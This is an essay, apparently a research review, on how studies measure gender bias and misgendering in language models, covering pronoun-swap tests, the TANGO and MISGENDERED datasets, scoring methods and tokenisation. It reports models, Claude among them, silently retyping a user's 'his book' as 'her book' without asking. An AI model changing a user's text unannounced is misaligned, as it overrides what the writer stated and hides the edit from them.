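Now suppose it changes "his" back to "her" in 80 of the 100 runs. In those 80, it writes about a woman and uses "decisive" 32 times. In the other 20, it writes about a man and uses the word 14 times. The total is 46, and the gap has shrunk to 6 points, although the model is just as biased as before. If $u$ is the share of runs in which the model undoes the swap, then

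$$\text{measured gap}=(1-u)\times\text{real gap}$$

| Share of swaps undone | "Decisive" in the "her" version | "Decisive" in the "his" version | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 80% | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gap one fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many runs. So if two models are equally biased, the one that ignores the given pronoun will look fairer than the one that uses it.

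Corrected pronouns can distort a fairness score, but there is no evidence that they affected the index. Shan and colleagues used the same 200 sentence openings to measure sentiment, toxicity and similarity of meaning, and they first removed any that contained names, nationalities, occupations or words like "husband". This means no name in the prompt can clash with the pronoun. A model could still replace "co" with "they", but the researchers don't report this for these prompts.

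A swap can also fail without a visible edit if the model reads "his" but still treats Maria as a woman. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of swap matters. Models rated the urgency of emergency patients on a five-point scale, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The female version got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.34 times as often for Gemini-3-Flash.

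They then changed the gender but kept the name. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.57 and Gemini's fell to 1.00, which means Gemini no longer leaned either way. The unchanged name may have weakened the swap, or names may have their own effect. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it changed the patient's stated gender, not just a pronoun. Still, a researcher who tried only the narrower swap would have missed the bias in Gemini.

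### Differences that come from noise

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between two outputs as a reaction to gender. In an example from Shan and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro continued a sentence about someone shocked by a police officer's notes. The notes were detailed and accurate when the prompt used "he", but skewed when it used "co". The researchers present this as a failure of sentiment neutrality, but the model sampled each continuation at random, so two runs with "he" might have differed just as much. They also found that the differences had no consistent direction across such examples.

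Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how large this noise can be. They gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence in each question instead changed 14.1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When they applied similar baselines to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

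Not all such biases are noise. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when they asked models to identify people's occupations from their biographies. The direction in which answers change is useful evidence, because paraphrasing should push them both ways about equally. A ratio like DeepSeek's 2.15 in the triage test is therefore hard to explain by general sensitivity to wording.

Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, measure the noise within the test itself. They have a model write many continuations about John and many about Jane, then turn John's into texts about Jane, so that every comparison is between two texts about the same person. If $\mathbb{B}$ is the average difference between the two groups of texts, and $\mathbb{V}_1$ and $\mathbb{V}_2$ are the average differences within each group, the score is

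$$\mathcal{F}=\frac{\mathbb{B}^2}{\mathbb{V}_1\mathbb{V}_2}$$

A score near 1 means the groups differ no more than random sampling would explain. Five of the six models tested showed a significant difference between the groups. Continuations written for John mentioned finance and technology more, while those written for Jane mentioned family and hobbies more.

None of these baselines would detect an undone swap. A model that changed every "his" back to "her" would get a score near 1 and look unbiased. A counterfactual test therefore needs both a measure of noise and a check that the model kept the swapped pronouns.

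### Are the mismatched sentences reasonable?

One could object that "Sophia … his" is an artefact of the test, since a program swapped the pronouns, and that a model shouldn't score lower for correcting a mismatch any editor would query.

Researchers who build such datasets have long treated these sentences as a problem. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an earlier method that did not swap gendered words referring to a named person, since "Elizabeth … she … queen" would otherwise become "Elizabeth … he … king". The paper instead swaps the names as well. *Counter-GAP* (2023) also keeps names and pronouns consistent, and excludes swaps that contradict common knowledge, such as changing a historical figure's gender. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), the researchers checked 500 mechanically swapped sentences and judged 22 incorrect,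 mostly because of pronoun errors such as "she" after a male name.

Some of the sentences in these datasets are faulty. Shan and colleagues print a prompt in which "aer gained some fame", although their own list gives "ae" as the subject form. In the 2022 check, one of the incorrect sentences used "she" for Onelki Garcia, a real baseball pitcher who is a man. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out more generally that swaps based on word lists and templates ignore grammar and context.

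"Sophia … his" is grammatical, and because Sophia is invented, the pronoun can't be factually wrong. Real people also have names and pronouns that others don't expect to see together. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) give the examples of Nicola and Andrea, which are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. They also cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who changed their names chose a gender-neutral one, though the other half's names didn't necessarily clash with their pronouns.

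Software that infers gender or race from names can be badly wrong. An evaluation that Gautam and colleagues discuss compared such inferences with what nearly 20,000 authors reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool, and reached 100% for some groups. The errors are especially frequent for nonbinary people, because most such software has no category for them. A test without mismatches would leave out many of the people for whom inference is most likely to fail.

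The objection limits what the test can show. In half of the prompts that pair "he" or "she" with a gendered name, the two clash. That must be far more often than in ordinary writing, so the error rate doesn't predict how often users will see a wrong pronoun. A changed pronoun also doesn't prove prejudice, since the model may have taken it for a typo. These are reasons to separate the mismatched prompts from the rest, not to remove them. An editor who doubted a word would ask the writer about it, whereas Claude changed the pronoun without asking.

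### Designing a better test

The simplest remedy is to begin the prompt with a statement such as "Sophia uses he/him pronouns", so that changing "his" can no longer be defended as correcting a possible typo. But this makes the test easier than most real texts, which use pronouns without announcing them. Running the same sentences with and without the statement would show how many of the changes come from doubt about what the writer meant.

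Researchers should also report accuracy by type of name. For the hypothetical model that corrects only "he" and "she", the breakdown makes the problem obvious:

| Type of antecedent | Accuracy for "he" | Accuracy for "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine names | 0 | 0.95 |
| Masculine names | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gender-neutral names | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Descriptions such as "the janitor" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All prompts | 0.71 | 0.71 |

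Shan and colleagues already have the data for this table. Each cell would contain 50 prompts, plenty to detect a drop from 0.95 to near zero. Publishing the mean accuracy next to GDR would also help, though in the example the mean falls only from 0.62 to 0.58, which a reader could easily overlook.

Gender-neutral names avoid a clash between name and pronoun. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, August 2026) uses one for an invented employee, Alex Wilson. Fourteen models rated how likeable and easy to get on with Alex seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The profiles differed only in whether they used "he", "she" or "they". Over three runs per version, the average ratings were 5.39 for "he", 5.28 for "she" and 5.32 for "they", with no statistically significant difference.

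The same study also tests changing names and pronouns together, so that Dominic Reyes becomes Dominique Reyes and "he" becomes "she". Across six pairs of profiles, the average rating was 4.22 for the original versions and 4.21 for the swapped ones. Changing both keeps each profile natural, but if the ratings had differed, the researchers couldn't have told whether the name or the pronoun was the cause. A difference between the Alex profiles could only have come from the pronoun.

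A null result from the Alex test is still limited evidence. The test used one profile, and with only 14 models it could easily have missed a real but modest difference. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that models are free of gender bias. Small changes of this kind affect models in other tasks. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that models from six families were more likely to judge a sentence "fair" when its subject was nonbinary.

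The researchers also can't tell from a numerical rating whether the model registered the pronoun. Psychologists address this problem with a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed what the experimenter changed. Here, the researchers could ask each model to write one more sentence about Alex and see which pronoun it uses. Neutral names also have limits, because a name that is neutral in one country may not be in another, and a test that uses only neutral names can't detect what happened to Sophia.

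To detect that, researchers need to record any changes the model makes to the prompt. They can compare the start of each reply with the prompt, word by word, and note whether the model repeated the text exactly, repeated it with changes, or continued without repeating it. This record also helps them count pronouns correctly. If a model copies "his book" and then writes "she", a program that counts every pronoun will score the reply as half correct, even though the model got the only new pronoun wrong.

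Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues used a similar check for another purpose. When GPT-3.5 turned texts about John into texts about Jane, they discarded any version that didn't open with the expected sentence, still mentioned John, or differed too much from the original. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the versions passed. A pronoun test should keep replies that fail such a check and count them separately, because discarding them would remove the silent substitutions from the results.

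## Two ways of measuring misgendering that disagree

The sentence about Sophia and "his book" comes from a template in TANGO, the dataset behind the pronoun test in the fairness index. Another version is about Casey and "their book". That pronoun test scores what models write freely. Other researchers have measured misgendering by giving models a prewritten sentence with a blank for the pronoun. The two kinds of test are supposed to measure the same thing, but when researchers ran both on the same material in 2025, the results conflicted for about one prompt in five.

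### How TANGO works

Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, took their sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki. They kept sentences in which a pronoun clearly referred back to the subject, then replaced the subject with a name (such as Casey or Charlotte) or a description (such as "the cellist in my orchestra"). They combined these with six pronoun sets (he, she, they, xe, ey and fae), which produced 2,880 prompts, 480 for each set.

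Readers accept singular "they" more easily for a socially distant person than for someone with a name. The researchers included the descriptions to see whether models do too.

To score a continuation, a program has to find the pronoun that refers to Casey. The usual tool is a coreference resolver, which links pronouns to their antecedents. The researchers tested two resolvers on 30 sentences. Both linked "he", "she" and "they" correctly every time but never linked a neopronoun correctly. One of them silently changed "ey" to "hey".

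They settled on a much simpler method, the first-pronoun rule. A program finds the first pronoun in the continuation and checks whether it belongs to the same set as the pronoun in the prompt. This is reasonable when the text is about one person, but a model can introduce a second person.

To check the rule, the researchers had three crowd workers label each of 1,200 continuations. The rule matched the majority label for 85% of GPT-2's continuations, 89% of GPT-Neo's and 95% of OPT's. (GPT-Neo and OPT are open models built as alternatives to GPT-3.) The workers also made mistakes. In a screening task, their error rate on neopronouns fell from 45% to 17% after a short lesson.

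By the workers' labels, the models kept the given pronoun this often:

| Model | "He" or "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| OPT | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

OPT's score on neopronouns overstates how well it handled them, because its continuations often just repeated the prompt, pronoun included. The workers rated the continuations' coherence at about 2.6 out of 5. ChatGPT, which the researchers tested separately, kept "he" or "she" 96% of the time, "they" 95% and neopronouns 74%. So even in early 2023 the best model kept "they" almost as often as "he" or "she", and the figures in the table are mainly of historical interest.

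### Likely text and correct pronouns

Ovalle and colleagues also measured how likely the models found the prompts themselves. They used perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. For the largest OPT model in the study, the averages were:

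| Subject of the prompt | "He" or "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 136 | 152 | 314 |
| Description | 97 | 108 | 209 |

(I.e. text with neopronouns is the least expected, and text with descriptions is more expected than text with names. The other models show broadly the same thing, but the appendix lists identical perplexities for two sizes of GPT-2 and for two sizes of GPT-Neo, which looks like a copying error.)

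The human pattern for "they" does show up in the continuations. The largest version of each model kept "they" more often after a description than after a name: 0.53 against 0.44 for GPT-2, 0.48 against 0.44 for GPT-Neo, and 0.40 against 0.33 for OPT. The differences are modest, but they mean that these models are more likely to misgender a nonbinary person introduced by name than one introduced by a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra".

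Perplexity doesn't always predict misgendering in these results, though it is much easier to compute than a label for free text. With the largest GPT-2, prompts with neopronouns had lower perplexity when they used a description (249 against 298), but the model kept the neopronoun only about half as often (0.08 against 0.17). A high perplexity for "xe" partly reflects how rare the word is, which is different from whether a model will use "xe" again after seeing it once.

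### Two scores for the same prompt

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Measuring LLM Misgendering*, compared the two kinds of test directly.

Probability-based scoring picks the pronoun that makes a fixed text with a blank most likely:

$$\hat p=\underset{p\,\in\,\{\text{he, she, they, xe}\}}{\arg\max}\;P(\text{text with } p \text{ in the blank})$$

The model passes if $\hat p$ is the given pronoun. The MISGENDERED dataset, which declares a person's pronouns before the blank, uses this method. So does Gautam and colleagues' RUFF dataset, which identifies people by occupation.

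Generation-based scoring lets the model write, then applies the first-pronoun rule. TANGO uses this one.

To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed both scores for the same material, so they converted each dataset into the other format. For MISGENDERED and RUFF, they cut the text off just before the blank and had the model continue from there. In a second version, they filled in the correct pronoun, kept the rest of the sentence and had the model continue after it. For TANGO, they turned a model's continuations into sentences with a blank and checked which pronoun the same model gave the highest probability there.

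One example gives "they" as the pronoun for someone called Jaime. Llama, Meta's open model, rated "they" the most likely of the four pronouns in the fixed sentence, so it passed. But when Llama wrote its own continuation, it used "she" for Jaime.

The same probabilities can give a model a perfect score on the fixed-sentence test and make it fail the free-text test more often than not. As an invented example, suppose that after a text about Jaime, whose pronoun is "they", the model gives "they" a probability of 0.30 as the next token, "she" 0.25, "he" 0.15 and "xe" 0.01, with the remaining 0.29 spread over everything else. If the rest of the fixed sentence is equally likely after each pronoun, "they" wins every time. In free text, the software samples from these probabilities. Among continuations that open with one of the four pronouns, "they" comes first in 0.30/0.71, or 42%, and a wrong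 pronoun comes first in the other 58%.

The slides for a talk on the same work, *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), show the reverse. The prompt states that Reise uses xe/xem/xyrs and was very stoic. In the fixed sentence, about how Reise "rarely showed any emotion", the most likely pronoun was "he". When the model generated its own text, it eventually used the correct pronoun: "Xe would never cry." The fixed sentence required a pronoun at a point where the model would otherwise have written something else first.

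### How often the scores conflict

The comparison covered the three datasets, four pronouns (he, she, they and xe) and six open models, two each from the Llama, Mixtral and OLMo families. The researchers left out closed models because outsiders can't check whether those models were trained on the test sentences.

The two scores conflicted on 20.2% of instances overall and on 24.2% for "xe". The methods could also disagree about a whole dataset or about how models compare, so a developer deciding between two models might pick a different one depending on the method.

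The two scores agreed in about 80% of cases, but on MISGENDERED the correlation between them was close to zero. The researchers report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when two pass/fail tests always match, 0 when one is no help in predicting the other, and −1 when they always differ. Across the six models and four pronouns, the MCC ranged from −0.05 to 0.18. They couldn't calculate it for the larger Mixtral model on "xe" because that model passed every probability-based test, leaving no variation to correlate.

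High agreement with no correlation sounds contradictory, so here is an example with invented counts. If $a$ is the number of prompts that pass both tests, $b$ and $c$ the numbers that pass only one, and $d$ the number that fail both, then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

| 100 invented prompts | Pass both | Pass fixed sentence only | Pass free text only | Fail both | Agreement | MCC |
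|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Errors are common | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 82% | 0.64 |

In the first row, 90 prompts pass the fixed-sentence test, and 81 of them (90%) also pass in free text. Of the 10 that fail the fixed-sentence test, 9 (also 90%) pass in free text, so the first result doesn't help predict the second. The tests agree on 82% of prompts only because most prompts pass each test. In the second row, the tests agree equally often, but prompts that pass one test are much more likely to pass the other than prompts that fail it.

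The researchers attribute the near-zero correlations to this kind of imbalance. I think that is only part of the explanation. Imbalance explains why raw agreement can be high even when the correlation is low, but it doesn't force the correlation to zero. If the same ten prompts had failed both tests, errors would be just as rare and the MCC would be 1. The low values mean that the prompts that fail one test mostly pass the other.

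Some of the disagreement could be due to chance in the sampling. The researchers generated five continuations per prompt, and on MISGENDERED the result varied from one continuation to the next, especially for "xe" and in the smaller Llama model. If a free-text result is partly random, no other test can predict it well. The first row of the table also shows that two uncorrelated tests can still give the same average, 90%. So a near-zero correlation is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know *which* names or sentences lead to misgendering than for someone who only wants an overall error rate.

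On TANGO, the scores matched much better, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers conclude that the fixed sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF are unlike anything these models would write, so they are a doubtful guide to the models' own writing. That seems plausible, but agreement is also easier to get on TANGO because its fixed sentences are the model's own continuations. The words after the blank were generated to follow the original pronoun, so one would expect the model to prefer that pronoun when asked again.

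### What people found in 2,400 continuations

Two of the researchers, both experts on English pronouns, then read 2,400 continuations from the converted MISGENDERED and RUFF prompts. They marked each one as using the right pronoun, misgendering the person, or containing no pronoun, and noted any added gendered words such as "man" or "girl". They agreed on the pronoun label for 96% of the 200 continuations that both of them read.

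For many models, the first-pronoun rule agreed with the human labels less often than that. It also got 5–15% of labels wrong in the original TANGO check. Both results suggest that a small difference between two models' scores may not mean much unless somebody has read the outputs.

The rule checks only the first pronoun, so it misses the misgendering in a continuation that starts with "they" and switches to "she" two sentences later. It also doesn't check whom that pronoun refers to. If a text about Jaime first mentions Jaime's brother and "his" car, the rule records misgendering where there is none.

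Other problems don't show up as errors at all, because the rule isn't looking for them:

- Models often avoided pronouns and repeated the name or occupation. OLMo-13B did this a lot, and the larger Llama model did it particularly for "xe", while it used the other pronouns correctly. For the comparison with the rule, the researchers counted this as not misgendering, which is fair as far as it goes, but a model that can only write about "xe" users by repeating their names isn't treating everyone alike.
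- Models added gendered nouns. After a prompt declaring that Elizabeth uses he/him/his, some insisted that "Elizabeth is a girl". If the next sentence began with "He", the continuation would pass. This happened more with MISGENDERED than with RUFF, presumably because names invite guesses about gender that occupations don't.
- Some continuations commented on pronouns instead of just using them, as DeepSeek R1 did with Sophia.
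- Models sometimes gave everyone in the scene the same pronoun, so that a programmer who used "xe" had a boss who used "xe" too. This passes, though it suggests that the model may have picked up the word without attaching it to a person.

The researchers are careful about the second of these, because some men who use "he" might not object to every feminine word, and whether "girl" misgenders a real person named Elizabeth depends on that person.

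Models did better when the prompt used the correct pronoun once more after declaring it. The extra "his" or "xe" may work as evidence about the person, or it may only make the word easier to repeat.

### Which test to use

Subramonian and colleagues first recommend matching the test to the use. A developer whose product writes stories should test free text, and one whose product ranks ready-made sentences by probability can test probabilities. They also recommend counting more than pronouns, accepting that the same word can be respectful in one context and not in another, and giving the people most affected by misgendering a central role in defining and measuring it.

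I agree with the first recommendation, but anyone who chooses free text still has to decide which free-text measure to use. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven measures of bias on eight models and found that measures of the same type often behaved independently of each other, whether they scored generated text or used probabilities.

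A more basic limitation of probability-based scoring is that it cannot detect silent substitution, because the researcher supplies every word and the model never retypes "his book" as "her book". The scores can show that a model assigns "her" a higher probability after "Sophia", which is a reason to suspect that it will make the change, but only text the model writes itself can show whether it does.

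The first-pronoun rule isn't enough to catch it, however. Here is how it would score some possible replies to the Sophia prompt, if a reply with no pronoun counts as a pass:

| Reply | Rule | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Retypes the sentence with "her book", continues with "she" | Fail | Silent substitution |
| Copies "his book" correctly, continues with "she" | Pass | Silent substitution |
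| Asks whether "his" is a typo for "her" | Pass | Open query |
| Continues with "Sophia" throughout | Pass | Avoidance |
| Continues with "he", but calls Sophia "a gifted woman" | Pass | Right pronoun, added gendered noun |
| Mentions a reader and "her" letter, then uses "he" for Sophia | Fail | Kept the given pronoun |

The rule correctly identifies a failure only in the first row. The second row is the most worrying because it repeats the OPT problem, where a reply that copies the prompt passes before the model has produced a pronoun of its own. Comparing each reply with the prompt would detect this copying. Scoring the last row correctly requires a method that can work out who "her" refers to.

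The replies still need a judge, and because there are thousands of them, the obvious choice is another language model. This could work, but according to the slides, such judges can mishandle neopronouns and certain names, so a developer would have to check the judge against people first. Raw agreement is the wrong measure for that check because it includes agreement expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement scores by 33 to 41 percentage points.

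Agreement rates can mislead because silent substitutions are probably rare in ordinary text. If 2 replies in 100 contain one, a judge that never reports any will agree with a careful human reader 98% of the time. A developer should therefore also report what share of the substitutions found by people the judge also found, which would be zero for this judge.

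## When pronouns are declared outright

In 2023, language models often used the pronouns a name suggested, even when told something like "Sophia's pronouns are he/him." By mid-2025, the best models followed declared pronouns, including neopronouns, more than 90% of the time in a simple test. Other models from that year did much worse, and there is very little evidence about long texts or conversations.

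### Filling a blank after a declaration

Tamanna Hossain, Sunipa Dev and Sameer Singh built *MISGENDERED*, the dataset on which fixed-sentence and free-text scores barely correlated. Each item declares a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank for one of them. In one item, Aamari uses xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself and has published a book, and the blank in an invitation to "[PRONOUN] book signing event" should be filled with "xyr".

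The researchers wrote ten sentences for each of the five grammatical forms and combined them with 11 pronoun sets and 500 American first names. Of the names, 100 were strongly associated with women, 100 with men, and 300 with neither. That makes 275,000 combinations, or about 3.8 million when each is used with 14 wordings of the declaration.

They tested 19 open models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each blank had 11 possible pronouns in the right grammatical form, and the one a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer, so random guessing would score about 9%.

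With no worked examples in the prompt (the zero-shot setting), the models averaged 75.9% accuracy on "he" and "she". The published abstract gives 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns, which is worse than guessing. A revised version that adds Meta's LLaMA gives 34.2% and 7.7%.

One extra model could easily account for the rise in the average score for "they", because LLaMA scored 92.5% on it in one setting. The largest OPT model scored 94.2% and the smallest 21.2%. So a few models could already use a declared "they" in 2023, though the average doesn't show this.

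### Declarations against names

The results by type of name show how far a declaration could override what the name suggested:

| Type of name | Declared "he" | Declared "she" | Declared "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 34.7% | 91.4% | 27.3% |
| Male | 92.1% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Unisex | 83.3% | 81.9% | 38.3% |

A person called Sophia who declared "he" would have been in the worst cell for "he", at about one in three.

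The declarations did have some effect. If they had none, a model would give the same answer for a given name and sentence whichever pronouns the text declared. That answer could be correct for at most one of "he", "she" and "they", so the three accuracies for female names could add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 153%.

For neopronouns, the ten names with the highest accuracy included True, Freedom, Germany and Vegas, which don't look much like first names. The ten names with the lowest accuracy were all female, such as Katherine and Margaret.

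The wording of the declaration also mattered. Putting the pronouns in brackets after the name gave higher accuracy than declaring them in a full sentence for "he" and "she" (82.2% against 69.5%) and for "they" (40.9% against 27.4%). For neopronouns, the full sentence was better (9.5% against 5.9%). Listing all five forms of a neopronoun instead of two raised accuracy from 4.8% to 9.4%. This is awkward for people who use neopronouns, because the usual short declaration, "xe/xem", omits forms such as "xyr" and "xemself".

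### Adding worked examples

The researchers also tried few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt before the item to be answered and doesn't change the model itself. LLaMA's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7% with 20 examples. The accuracy of GPT-J, another open model, rose from 6.7% to 45.4% with six examples but fell to 24.8% with ten.

The same examples made two of the three models worse at "they". With two examples, OPT fell from 94.2% to 69.2% and LLaMA from 92.5% to 66.1%. How Hossain and colleagues chose the examples may explain this. They drew them at random but left out the pronoun being tested, so a prompt that tested "they" never showed "they" in use. Eight of the ten remaining sets were neopronouns, so a model could have learned to answer with an unusual word instead of following the declaration.

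### Five models in July 2025

Tang and colleagues ran an extended version of the test, MISGENDERED+, on the five newer models whose reading of "Abigail … he" came up earlier. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without worked examples, then with them. The last column averages Tang and colleagues' results for the eight neopronoun sets.

| Model | "He" | "She" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
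| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 93.3% | 95.2 → 95.9% | 98.2 → 99.4% | 96.8 → 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 → 86.4% | 94.1 → 89.0% | 99.1 → 96.3% | 97.8 → 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 → 80.3% | 86.4 → 85.1% | 94.2 → 98.4% | 73.9 → 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 → 76.3% | 88.8 → 80.6% | 64.4 → 79.4% | 61.8 → 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 → 77.9% | 15.7 → 83.6% | 24.0 → 99.7% | 30.7 → 89.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude handled neopronouns about as well as "he" and "she", and Claude handled them better. This is a big change from 2023, though part of the change comes from comparing small base models with much larger chat models.

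Worked examples significantly improved every model's average accuracy on neopronouns, but accuracy on "he" fell for every model except DeepSeek-V3. Tang and colleagues' claim that the examples significantly improved every model therefore doesn't hold for "he". With examples, Claude was right 100% of the time on "xe" and 86.4% on "he". If the examples mostly showed neopronouns, the drop on "he" could be the same problem that OPT and LLaMA had with "they", but the paper doesn't describe the examples.

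DeepSeek-V3's 21% on "he" seems more likely to reflect a problem with the format of its answers than a lack of English in its training, which is what Tang and colleagues suggest. The same model identified people as male from "he" almost 90% of the time or more, whatever the name. And a few examples can show a model what kind of answer the test expects, but they can't make up for missing English.

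Without examples, accuracy still depended on the pronoun's grammatical form. Qwen2.5 got 98.7% of subject pronouns right but only 57.2% of reflexives, and even GPT-4o dropped from 99.5% to 90.4%.

These results don't show whether a declaration fixes Claude's trouble with "he" after female names, because Tang and colleagues don't break them down by name. If they kept the original mix of names, in which one in five is female, we can roughly estimate the range. Claude got 9.8% of the "he" items wrong without examples. Its accuracy on female names would be 51% if all those errors involved female names, and about 90% if the errors were spread evenly. Without a declaration, it scored 41.7% when it had to infer the person's gender. The tasks differ, so even a clear gap between the scores would be only suggestive.

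### Inferring identity from pronouns

When the five models inferred a person's gender identity from a neopronoun, three had trouble only when the name was male. DeepSeek-V3 chose "non-binary" 70.1% of the time after male names and 99.5% after female ones. Qwen2.5 scored 77.6% and 98.3%, and Qwen-Turbo 65.7% and 97.7%. GPT-4o and Claude scored at least 97.7% with every type of name. Claude's weakness with female names and the three models' weakness with male names suggest that names don't affect all five models in the same way.

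The answer key counts everyone who uses a neopronoun as non-binary. A model that scores well on this task has therefore learned a common association, which is different from respecting what someone has declared.

### Beyond a single blank

Filling in one blank right after a pronoun declaration is about the easiest version of the task. When Shan and colleagues let models continue a text freely, the models often replaced neopronouns, and even the most accurate model had an average accuracy of only 0.75.

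Longer texts also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each pronoun right 98% of the time and a reference letter contains 20 pronouns. If the errors are independent, the chance of a letter without any is

$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

So about one letter in three would misgender its subject at least once. Real errors probably cluster, since a wrong pronoun becomes part of the context for the next one. More letters would then have no errors, and the rest would have more errors each.

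Some recent open models still do very badly with neopronouns. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The prompts came from TANGO, so they used a pronoun without announcing it. When that pronoun was "xe", 95% of the pronouns LLaDA wrote came from other sets.

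The researchers then wrote the correct subject pronoun into a suitable blank near the start of the reply and let the model fill in the rest. The error rate on the remaining pronouns fell sharply, from 72% to 38% for Dream with "ey", but LLaDA still got 58% of them wrong with "xe".

Understanding "they" is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models any more. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments was plural, was generic, or referred to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. Only one of the 73 annotators did better than the model. But a model that understands "they" in a comment can still write "she" for someone called Jaime, so this result doesn't replace a test of declared pronouns.

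No published study seems to have tested whether models keep using a declared pronoun over several turns of conversation. The nearest evidence comes from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), which measured how well models keep to other kinds of instruction over a long dialogue. Across 125 scenarios, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 100% for retention, GPT-5.4 94.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.4%. In one failure, a user told Claude at turn 8 to write like a Victorian correspondent, without contractions. Claude did so until turn 15, then used a contraction ("That's a great point!") in reply to an emotional message.

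A declared pronoun might last longer than a writing style because each correct use repeats it. But the person's name also recurs, and each time it suggests the pronoun that usually goes with it. A useful test would declare "he" for Sophia at the start, discuss something else for a while, and then ask for a paragraph about Sophia.

An application may fail to use a user's pronouns even when they are saved in the user's profile. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, count gender-neutral language as misgendering when the system has access to the user's preferred gendered pronouns. By this standard, "they" is a safe choice when a user's pronouns are unknown, but a mistake if the profile lists "she/her". Their experiments took gender from meeting transcripts, so the results don't show how well models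 use a saved profile. To test that, a researcher could save "xe/xem" in a profile, ask for a short biography, and check separately whether the application passed the pronouns to the model.

### Neopronouns in pieces

One proposed cause of these errors is how software divides text into tokens. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain split into several.

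*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examined this in Pythia, a family of small open models. Its tokeniser keeps "her" and "his" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em". The "he" and "she" pronouns average 1.20 tokens, with only "himself" and "herself" taking two, while neopronouns average 1.87. A piece like "em" also occurs in many unrelated words, which makes it harder for the model to learn that "xem" is a pronoun.

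Without training in neopronouns, the Pythia models chose "xe" less than 1% of the time when it was the declared pronoun. They also seemed not to treat "xe" as a pronoun, since in 85–95% of cases they preferred an ungrammatical version of the sentence with a word like "the" or "those" before "xe".

The researchers then trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies, after changing "he" or "she" to "xe" in 10% of them. With the original tokeniser, accuracy on "xe" rose to 14.5%. When they gave each form of "xe" its own token and trained on the same biographies, it rose to 37.8%. Training only the layer that stores the tokens' meanings raised it to 53.6%, but accuracy on "he" fell from 96.8% to 85.0%.

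The gap between 14.5% and 37.8% is good evidence that tokenisation matters, because the training text was the same. But tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Pythia's tokeniser splits every form of "thon", yet "thon" had the highest accuracy of any neopronoun in *MISGENDERED*, at 18.1%. "Co" scored only 2.1%, although it occurs in 172 million documents in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. Many of those occurrences are like the one in the Colorado address "Agate, CO", and don't help a model learn "co" as a pronoun.

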